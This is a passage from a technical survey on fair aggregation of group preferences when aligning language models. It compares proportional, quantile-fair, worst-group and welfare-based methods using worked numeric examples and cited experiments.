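The running example shows why, because its comparisons also fit a population in which 60% of people rank the responses a > c > b, 20% rank them a > b > c, and 20% rank them c > b > a. Nobody in that population ranks b first. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) proves the related result that, even with unlimited data, one can't verify from comparisons of a few options at a time whether a chosen set of options represents cohesive groups in proportion to their size.

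The comparisons do set an upper limit on each share. People whose favourite is response i choose it in every comparison, so their share w_i can't exceed the lowest rate at which i wins against any other response:

w_i ≤ u_i = min over j of P(i preferred to j)

The policy then gives each response a probability in proportion to its limit:

π(i) = u_i / Σ u_j

In the running example, response a wins at least 80% of its comparisons with any rival, while b and c each win 20% against their strongest rival. The limits are therefore 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The policy's probabilities are 67% for a and 17% each for b and c. Each response gets at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of its true share. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the comparisons without knowing the true shares.

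The guarantee gets weaker as the number of responses grows. Kim and colleagues prove that, with M responses, no method based on pooled comparisons can always give every response more than 2/M of its share. If every comparison splits evenly, some response must get a probability of at most 1/M, even though half the population may rank it first and the other half last. With ten responses, the half who rank it first might get only a fifth of their share, a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5.

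The uncertainty sometimes helps everyone. In the ten-group example with a compromise worth 0.99, the compromise beats each favourite 90% of the time, so its limit is 0.9 and each favourite's is 0.1. The policy gives the compromise 47% of the time even though nobody ranks it first. Each group gets a value of about 0.52, compared with 0.1 under random dictatorship.

Paraphrases are a bigger problem for language models. Suppose the list contains ten versions of b that everyone considers equally good. Each version still beats a and c 20% of the time, so each has a limit of 0.2. Together the ten versions get two thirds of the probability, although only 20% of users want any of them. In practice, the method would have to group responses by meaning before counting them.

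### The limit on misreporting

If a group with share w_k misreports its preferences, the probability of its favourite is at most

u_k / (u_k + 1 − w_k) ≤ (1 + w_k) / 2

where u_k is the favourite's limit when the group is honest. The second bound is loose, since it would let a 20% group raise its favourite to 60%. The first is often much tighter. It comes from the fact that the limits of the other responses can't add up to less than the share of people who favour them. For group B, it allows an increase from 17% to 20%.

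B can raise the probability of its favourite to 20% by pretending to rank c last. But c then disappears from the policy, and B's value falls from 0.27 to 0.2. The axiom covers only the probability of a group's favourite, which here differs from the group's welfare. Group A gains by ranking c last, but only from 0.78 to 0.80.

### Trading proportionality against the majority's choice

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. No rule can always choose the Condorcet winner and also satisfy proportional alignment. If 60% of people prefer a to b, the first principle requires "always a" and the second requires some b. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a point in between:

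π(i) ∝ u_i · exp(s · u_i)

At s = 0 this is the original policy. As s grows, it approaches the policy that always gives the response with the highest limit. That response is the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the running example, the probability of b falls from 17% at s = 0 to 11% at s = 1 and 1% at s = 5.

The researchers tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, using 100,000 sampled comparisons in each run. They measured the win rate, which is how often people preferred the policy's choice to a random film, and α, the smallest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices. At s = 0, the proportional method had a win rate of 60% and an α of 0.49, while standard preference training had a win rate of 78% and an α of 0. When one group misreported its preferences, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard training,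 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method at s = 1.

The limits averaged 0.19 per film, almost four times the average true share of 0.05 for 20 films. Kim and colleagues nonetheless describe this as a meaningfully tight estimate.

A language model has too many possible responses to compare them all, so the researchers train a selector to find the rival that most often beats each response. They use the response's win rate against that rival as the limit, then train the policy to match the resulting probabilities. They tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one task, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the others, 80% of simulated users wanted simple responses rather than PhD-level ones, or friendly responses rather than unfriendly ones, and the other 20% wanted the opposite.

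| Task | Measure | s = 0 | s = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate over the untrained model | 61.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| | α | 0.088 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Simple or PhD-level | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| | α | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | Win rate | 84.0% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| | α | 0.501 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The trade-off is clear for colours, but even at s = 0 the worst-represented colour got only 9% of its share. The other two tasks have only two kinds of response, so the limits are exact and α should be 1. An α of 0.143 means one group got a seventh of its share. If that was the minority, about 3% of responses were at PhD level instead of 20%. Kim and colleagues attribute the blurred trade-off to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the responses. The results are weak evidence that the method can make a real chatbot proportional.

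### Comparing a policy with all possible policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari and colleagues look for one policy to serve a group of people who each have their own rewards, and therefore their own best policy. They represent the possible policies as points in a geometric space. With one prompt and three responses, the space is a triangle whose corners are "always a", "always b" and "always c". For tasks with many steps, each point represents how often a policy takes each action in each situation.

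A person's score for a policy, described earlier as the share of policies that the person likes less, is then a share of the space's volume. For group A in the running example, a policy with value v has this score:

v² / 0.7 if v is at most 0.7, and 1 − (1 − v)² / 0.3 otherwise

So "always c" scores 0.70 for A, and a similar formula gives 0.60 for B. The scores don't depend on the scale of anyone's rewards, but comparing groups by rank assumes that a policy in the top 40% for one group is as good for that group as a policy in the top 40% is for any other.

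A policy is q-quantile fair if every person's score is at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves q = 1/e, or about 37%, however many people there are. The proof uses the central policy, which lies at the space's centre of gravity. Any flat cut through that point leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side, and the policies a person likes less than the central one all lie on one side of such a cut. For one prompt, the central policy gives every response equal probability. With three responses, the guarantee rises to 44%, and in the running example the central policy scores 46% for A and 47% for B.

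No higher guarantee is possible in general. Suppose each person objects to a different response and is indifferent among the others. Whatever the policy, at least one response gets an equal share of the probability or more, and with many responses the person who objects to it gives the policy a score of at most about 37%. (The paper's own example has each person wanting a different response, which actually allows 63%.)

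The central policy does not depend on what people want, so the researchers search for the highest achievable q. For each trial value, they find the reward each person needs to reach that score, then use linear programming to check whether a single policy can meet all the requirements. If one can, they raise q; otherwise they lower it.

When each group counts as one person, quantile fairness does not depend on group size, so it belongs with the worst-group objective. The same geometry also supports a rule that depends on size, the proportional veto core, which lets x% of people veto x% of the policies. More precisely, a coalition of x% of people blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than (100 − x)% of the policy space. A coalition of 60% therefore needs to agree on more than 40% of the space, and a coalition of 20% on more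 than 80%.

### Tests on warehouse monitoring

Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time. People cared about different warehouses, and each person's penalties for incidents were on a different scale. The table shows the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality, and Nash welfare, the geometric mean of people's values. The researchers rescaled each person's values to run from 0 to 1 before calculating both.

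| Rule | Gini, 5 people with one warehouse each | Nash welfare | Gini, 10 people with random sets of warehouses | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Most people scoring at least 90% | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Highest total score (Borda) | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
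| Highest minimum score (quantile fairness) | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

Quantile fairness produced the most equal outcomes, and adding up the scores did almost as well. Maximising the minimum reward did badly, but the test favoured rules that ignore scale, because it evaluated outcomes with rescaled rewards while this rule used the raw ones. If one person's penalties were larger because incidents really hurt them more, giving that person priority could have been right. Maximising the minimum rescaled reward would have been a fairer comparison.

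Alamdari and colleagues say that the approach needs better algorithms to scale beyond thousands of people, situations and actions. The scores also become much less informative when there are many responses. Suppose a group values half of 1,000 responses at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all policies in the space then have a value close to 0.5, so a policy with a value of 0.55 gets a score above 99.9%, almost the same as a perfect policy.

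### Proportional choice in the two-group example

The table applies these rules to the running example. The last two columns give the share of possible policies that each group likes no better than the one the rule chooses.

| Policy | Risk to A | Risk to B | Average over users | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship: a 80%, b 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 87% | 7% |
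| Kim and colleagues' policy | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 84% | 12% |
| a 33%, c 67% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 87% | 27% |
| Always c | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 70% | 60% |
| Quantile fairness: c 95%, b 5% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 64% | 64% |
| Worst-group objective: c 91%, b 9% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 58% | 67% |

A supporter of random dictatorship can say that it treats every user as an equal and gives B what it actually wants a fifth of the time, whereas "always c" never does. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, defend this idea with an example of two children who want the front seat of a car. If one child always gets the second-best seat while the other alternates between the front and the worst seat, their average satisfaction may be equal, but only one of them ever sits in front. Caiata and colleagues conclude that any value lost by refusing compromises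 results from giving everyone an equal say and shouldn't count as a defect. Halpern and colleagues also repeat a long-standing complaint that rules rewarding broad acceptability favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

Group B can reply that 80% of the responses it receives are worthless. Members of A also get a worthless response 20% of the time, so 32% of all responses are worthless to the people who receive them. "Always c" has the same average risk, halves B's risk and never gives anyone a worthless response.

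The third row is a harder case for supporters of the lottery. A policy that gives response a one third of the time and c otherwise leaves A as well off as the lottery does and doubles B's value from 0.2 to 0.4. Raising the probability of a to 40% would make both groups strictly better off than under the lottery. The Pareto axiom of Kim and colleagues doesn't rule out this inefficiency, because it compares single responses and not mixtures. An equal say in the procedure is reasonable to want, but it's hard to see why either group would insist on it when both prefer another policy.

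A group's influence can depend on its size without this waste. The proportional veto core requires a score of about 80% for A and 20% for B, and excludes any policy if both groups prefer another. It excludes random dictatorship because B can veto it. The remaining policies give only a and c, with a between 18% and 42% of the time. If B were 1% of users, the range for a would be 82% to 87%, so a very small group would still have some influence, but far less than under the worst-group objective.

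## What these methods guarantee and what they do not

A policy can have a low training loss for a group and still give that group poor responses, so the value of a guarantee depends on what the method measures. The table compares the main methods. "Robust training" again means Group Robust Preference Optimization.

| Method | What it measures | What the developer deploys | Group labels needed | Guarantee, if the assumptions hold | Largest test |
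|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARO | Accuracy of the reward model on each group's choices | Shared reward model or policy | In training | Nearly equal average probability of predicting each group's choices | Reward models built from three small language models |
| CVaR over individuals | Average loss of the worst-off fraction | Shared policy | None | An upper limit on the risk of any group at least as large as that fraction | Recommendations for 22,178 shoppers |
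| MaxMin-RLHF | Reward | Shared policy | None, but it must know who made each comparison | The highest possible reward for the group with the lowest | A 7-billion-parameter model and simulated annotators |
| Robust training | Preference-training loss | Group-conditioned policy | In training and use | The lowest possible worst-group loss | A 2-billion-parameter model and survey answers from five countries |
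| Min-max regret | Regret | Shared policy or lottery | None, but it must know who made each comparison | The smallest worst-type regret that a lottery over the types' policies can reach | A 7-billion-parameter model and 1,500 simulated people |
| GLHF | Welfare compared with the group's best lottery | Group-conditioned policy | In training and use | At β = 4, nearly half of each listed group's best welfare | Ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people |
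| Welfare floor | Reward | Shared policy | In training | A reward at or above the floor for the protected group | About 74,000 pairs of chatbot responses |
| Population-proportional alignment | Share of people who rank each response first | Shared policy | None | A known fraction of that share for each response | A 3-billion-parameter model and simulated users |
| Quantile fairness | Rank of the policy among all possible policies | Shared policy | Each person's rewards | Everyone likes at least 37% of possible policies less | Simulated warehouse inspections |

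Chatbots often don't meet the guarantees' assumptions, such as convexity (for FARO and robust training) or a single prompt (for GLHF). In GLHF's main experiments, Brodkey and colleagues mostly simulated people who always choose the option they rate higher. GLHF's guarantee allows unlimited distortion in that case, but the method still worked well. With unlimited data, the guarantee is tightest when choices are very noisy (β of 0.5 or 1). At those noise levels, though, the version of GLHF that compares random pairs did slightly worse for the worst-off coffee group than no training did.

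None of the tests in the table asked members of a disadvantaged group to compare the resulting chatbot with an ordinary one.

### Low risk, equal risk and levelling down

In the running example, group A (80% of users) values responses a, b and c at 1, 0 and 0.7, and group B values them at 0, 1 and 0.6. "Always c" has the lowest worst-group risk of any single response, but the groups' risks are 0.3 and 0.4, so a low worst-group risk doesn't guarantee parity. Parity doesn't guarantee good treatment either, since a coin flip between a and b gives both groups a risk of 0.5, and both would prefer "always c".

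If lotteries are available, the worst-group objective happens to produce equal risks of 0.364 here, but a small change in the values can make the risks unequal. Suppose response b is worth only 0.6 to group B, the same as c. Then no policy can bring B's risk below 0.4, and "always c" gives B that risk and A a risk of 0.3. Equalising the risks without making B worse off would require replacing c with b a seventh of the time, which would raise A's risk to 0.4 and leave B's unchanged.

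Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term for cases where the better-off group's loss isn't needed to help the worse-off group. In the original example, moving from "always c" to the mixture that is best for the worst-off group isn't levelling down, because B's gain requires A's loss.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, and that it defeats the purpose of fairness research, which is to help disadvantaged people. The harm is clearest in medicine, where making a diagnostic system less accurate for one group can cause deaths in that group without saving anyone in another.

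The worst-group objective avoids the most serious part of this problem. Diana and colleagues point out that a policy that minimises the largest group risk is at least as good for every group as any equal-risk policy from the same set. If the equal-risk policy gives every group a risk of r, the smallest achievable worst-group risk is at most r, so no group's risk under the worst-group policy exceeds r. They suggest that this matters most when nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as when a model predicts which children are at risk of abuse, because raising the error rate for one group of these children takes nothing from a privileged group.

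But the objective can still level down when policies tie. In the modified example, "always c" and the mixture with one-seventh b both have a worst-group risk of 0.4, so the objective ranks them equally. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) proposes breaking ties by the risk of the next-worst group, then the one after that, and so on. Here, this rule selects "always c", as would choosing the tied policy with the lowest average risk. With three or more groups, the two rules can differ because the average gives larger groups more weight.

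Breaking ties by the next-worst group is difficult with estimated risks because a small misestimate can greatly change the result. In an example from Diana and colleagues, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% for three groups, and another has, say, 52%, 0% and 50%. The exact rule selects the first model. But if the developer overestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error as 51%, an equal mixture of the two models becomes acceptable, with error rates of 51%, 25% and 25%. This one-point overestimate halves the second group's error and raises the third group's from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues give a more stable definition, which limits the sum of the two highest errors, then of the three highest, and so on. They prove that a model that meets this definition on training data will approximately meet it on new data, provided there are enough examples from every group.

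Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum acceptable rate for every group, such as the share of cancers a screening system must detect. This resembles the welfare floors of Latham and Moharrami, and it gives no reason to make a group worse off once every group is above the minimum. The developer's choice of which rate to use matters, because a model that never predicts "positive" has no false positives in any group, and a chatbot that refuses every request would meet any limit on harmful responses. A floor for users therefore has to cover how much they benefit as well as how often they are harmed.

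### Combinations of groups

All these rules protect only the groups they are given. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves exactly the Black men and the white women in a population split evenly by race and gender. The classifier approves 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, but no Black women and no white men.

The same thing can happen with a shared policy. Suppose younger men and older women want response a, younger women and older men want response b, and the four combinations are equally common. "Always a" has a risk of 0.5 for women, men, younger people and older people, and so does a coin flip between a and b. The worst-group objective over those four groups is therefore the same for both policies, although "always a" never gives younger women and older men the response they want. GLHF's guarantee doesn't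 rule out "always a" either, since no fixed lottery does better for any of the four groups. Listing the combinations as groups would distinguish the policies, because the worst risk is then 1 under "always a" and 0.5 under the coin flip.

It would be impossible to protect every conceivable subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues note, any imperfect model is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore protect only subgroups that a simple rule can define from people's attributes, and for each one they limit

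(the subgroup's share of the population) × (its gap from the population rate)

Multiplying each subgroup's gap by its share keeps the data requirement manageable but weakens the protection of small groups. A subgroup of 1% with the largest possible gap scores no worse than a subgroup of 10% with a gap of 10 percentage points.

Checking all these subgroups is also computationally hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in this sense even for simple kinds of rule. Ordinary machine-learning methods still often do well on such problems, and the researchers used them to train classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes.

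A developer could also list every combination of attributes as a group in GLHF, but the smallest groups would need a lot of data. With ten yes/no attributes, each splitting the population in half independently, a group defined by all ten contains about 0.1% of users and needs a training set about 100 times as large as a 10% group does. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) makes the same objection to treating each combination as a new group.

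Treating every combination equally normally treats the broader groups equally too, but it may not if the smallest combinations are left out. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that a broad group such as "all women" can still do badly if some combinations within it are too small to give reliable results. It is safer to list the broad groups and the combinations together.

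Tests of language models suggest that combinations of attributes can matter in practice. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) measured disparate impact, the ratio between groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 means equal rates. When an older multilingual model, mBERT, predicted anxiety, the ratio was about 0.83 for single attributes and below 0.72 for combinations of five. One such combination was older, poorer women with little education who were not Kamba, a Kenyan ethnic group. Part of this drop may be noise, since groups defined by five attributes are small. On a test of numeracy, the ratio stayed near 1 for most combinations.

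Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models on the BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with socioeconomic status. When a question contained enough information to answer it, the models were more accurate on race and socioeconomic status if the right answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on race and gender if it contradicted one. A correction that worked for one combination could therefore make another worse. The right answer to the ambiguous questions was that there was not enough information, and the models gave it so often that few other answers remained to compare. Like FARO's results on BBQ, these results concern people mentioned in a prompt, not users.

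### A fair chance and a useful answer

A lottery can be fair even when its result isn't. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to a single kidney. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to one of them outright. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain why this is a problem for theories that judge only outcomes. If it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, such a theory implies that tossing a coin is no better than picking one.

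The worst-group objective ranks the coin flip above "always a", as Diamond does, because it averages each group's risk over the draw before taking the maximum across groups. "Always a" scores 1 and the coin flip scores 0.5. Taking the maximum after each draw and then averaging would give both policies a score of 1, since a and b each leave one group with nothing.

Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, compare the two measures for choosing the location of a public facility. If two people live two miles apart, building next to one of them at random gives each an average distance of one mile, the same as building halfway. But the person farther away always has to travel two miles, compared with one mile for the halfway point. The second measure is never lower than the first. In the running example they select different policies:

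| Policy | Largest average risk | Average of the largest risk after each draw |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip between a and b | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always c | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| c with probability 10/11, b with 1/11 | 0.364 | 0.455 |

No lottery beats "always c" on the second measure, because c is the only response that gives something to both groups.

The measures can give very different results. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example of dividing items of uncertain value. One division is envy-free on average but has only a 1% chance of being envy-free once people learn what their items are worth, while another is not envy-free on average but has a 99% chance of being so afterwards. This problem does not arise with the average welfare of all users, which is the same whichever way one calculates it.

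The better measure depends on how people use the system. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for averaging first, though they study agents that take a long series of actions. Averaging first also seems reasonable for a chatbot that makes a new random draw for each response, because a frequent user's good and bad luck will roughly even out. It is less reassuring to someone from group A who asks one important question and has a one in eleven chance of a worthless answer.

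The philosopher John Broome's defence of lotteries also applies less well to chatbots than to kidneys. According to *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Broome holds that when people have claims to something they can't all have, a chance of getting it is the next best thing, and stronger claims deserve larger chances. But a chatbot's answers aren't scarce, since giving response b to group B uses up nothing that group A needs. The groups compete only because a shared policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, and a developer can often fix that by letting users say what kind of answer they want.

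### When maximising welfare produces parity

Parity constraints ignore how much people gain or lose. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, ask whether a rule that does consider this would produce parity anyway. They use alpha fairness, which adds up

u^(1−α) / (1 − α)

over everyone, where u is a person's utility, and uses log u when α = 1. At α = 0 this is total utility, and as α grows it gives more and more priority to the worst-off. It ranks policies in the same way as the power mean behind the policy portfolios, with p = 1 − α.

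The decision-maker can select a fixed number of people for something like a loan or a job interview, and does best by choosing those whose selection adds most to the total. Suppose one candidate has a utility of 1 and would gain 0.8, and a disadvantaged candidate has 0.5 and would gain 0.6. At α = 0, the first candidate has priority. At α = 1, the gains are log(1.8/1) = 0.59 and log(1.1/0.5) = 0.79, so the disadvantaged candidate has priority.

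Maximizing alpha fairness gives demographic parity only if, at equal selection rates, the last person selected from each group adds the same amount to the objective. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, where disadvantaged people tend to gain somewhat less from selection and 60% of people are selected, parity occurs at α = 0.833. At α = 1, a common standard known as proportional fairness, the disadvantaged group should have the higher selection rate. The researchers conclude that parity often reflects only a modest concern for fairness. The exception is when selection would harm some people, such as borrowers who would default on a mortgage and lose their home. Alpha fairness never selects them, so no value of α gives parity in that scenario when the lender must approve 80% of applicants.

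The analysis of equalised odds covers only equal selection rates among qualified people. If there are exactly as many places as qualified candidates, maximising welfare produces this parity only by selecting exactly the qualified people, so the parity requires nothing beyond accuracy. With fewer places, this parity usually corresponds to a lower α than demographic parity does.

The same question applies to the running example, where parity means equal risk and the two groups are weighted equally. "Always c" maximises alpha fairness for every α up to about 3.6. Above that, the best policy mixes in some b, and the ratio of A's value to B's is 1.75^(1/α). The ratio approaches 1 only as α goes to infinity, where alpha fairness becomes the worst-group objective. At α = 10, A's value is still 0.66 and B's is 0.62. So in this example, no finite degree of concern for the worst-off group justifies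 exact parity.

These results depend on the zero point of utility. Chen and colleagues say that if some utilities are negative, one can shift all of them upwards. But this can change which candidate is preferred. In the loan example, adding 10 to both candidates' utilities gives gains of 0.070 and 0.056 at α = 1, so the first candidate is preferred again.

### How much equality costs

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves limits on equality that do not depend on a particular definition of loss. Suppose the lowest risk that any available policy can give some group is m, and let ε be everyone else's risk divided by that group's risk. If ε is at most 1, then

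average risk ≥ ε · m

When everyone else has a higher risk than the group, the right side is multiplied by their share of the population. To prove the bound, suppose the others' risk is ε times the group's, and the group's is at least m. Then both risks are at least ε · m, and so is their average.

In the modified example, where group B's risk can't fall below 0.4, equal risks require an average of at least 0.4. "Always c" has a ratio of 0.75 and an average of 0.32. Requiring equality therefore raises the average risk by at least 0.08 through levelling down, which a developer can avoid by accepting unequal risks. In the original example, the theorem imposes no constraint, because each group's favourite policy would reduce its risk to zero. No shared policy serves both groups well there because A and B favour different policies, while the theorem covers groups that are hard to serve under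 any policy.

Than's second theorem is that when data is limited and a perfect solution exists, any learning method has some task on which the expected ratio is at least 1/4. Perfect equality has a ratio of 1, which satisfies this bound, so the theorem doesn't establish any unfairness. Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially more data, based on a lower bound on average error. This bound holds for every setting of the fairness threshold, but the error doesn't depend on the threshold. In its strongest form, the bound shows that no method can learn every possible task, which was already known, and it doesn't show that fairness requires more data.

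### The price of knowing the group

Group-conditioned policies avoid much of the conflict in the running example, but they require information about each user. A user who writes "keep answers short" reveals little beyond that preference. Inferring a user's religion or ethnicity to guess the same preference is far more intrusive and may be less accurate, since most disagreement is within demographic groups.

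Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. It does not list age or gender, although discrimination law may still restrict their use. Methods that need group labels only in training can use annotators who have agreed to supply them, which is much easier than getting consent from every user of a chatbot.

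A group-conditioned policy can stereotype people even when its labels are lawful and accurate. Suppose 70% of older users have group B's preferences and 30% have group A's, and the proportions are reversed among younger users. The policy with the lowest risk for each age group gives every older user response b and every younger user response a. Both age groups then have a risk of 0.30, compared with 0.37 and 0.33 under "always c". But 30% of people in each age group get a worthless answer every time because of their age, which would not happen to anyone under "always c". A policy conditioned on what people say they want would give everyone their favourite response.

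Training a separate model for each group also prevents a small group from benefiting from what a shared model learns from other groups. Diana and colleagues give this as a reason to train one model for everyone.
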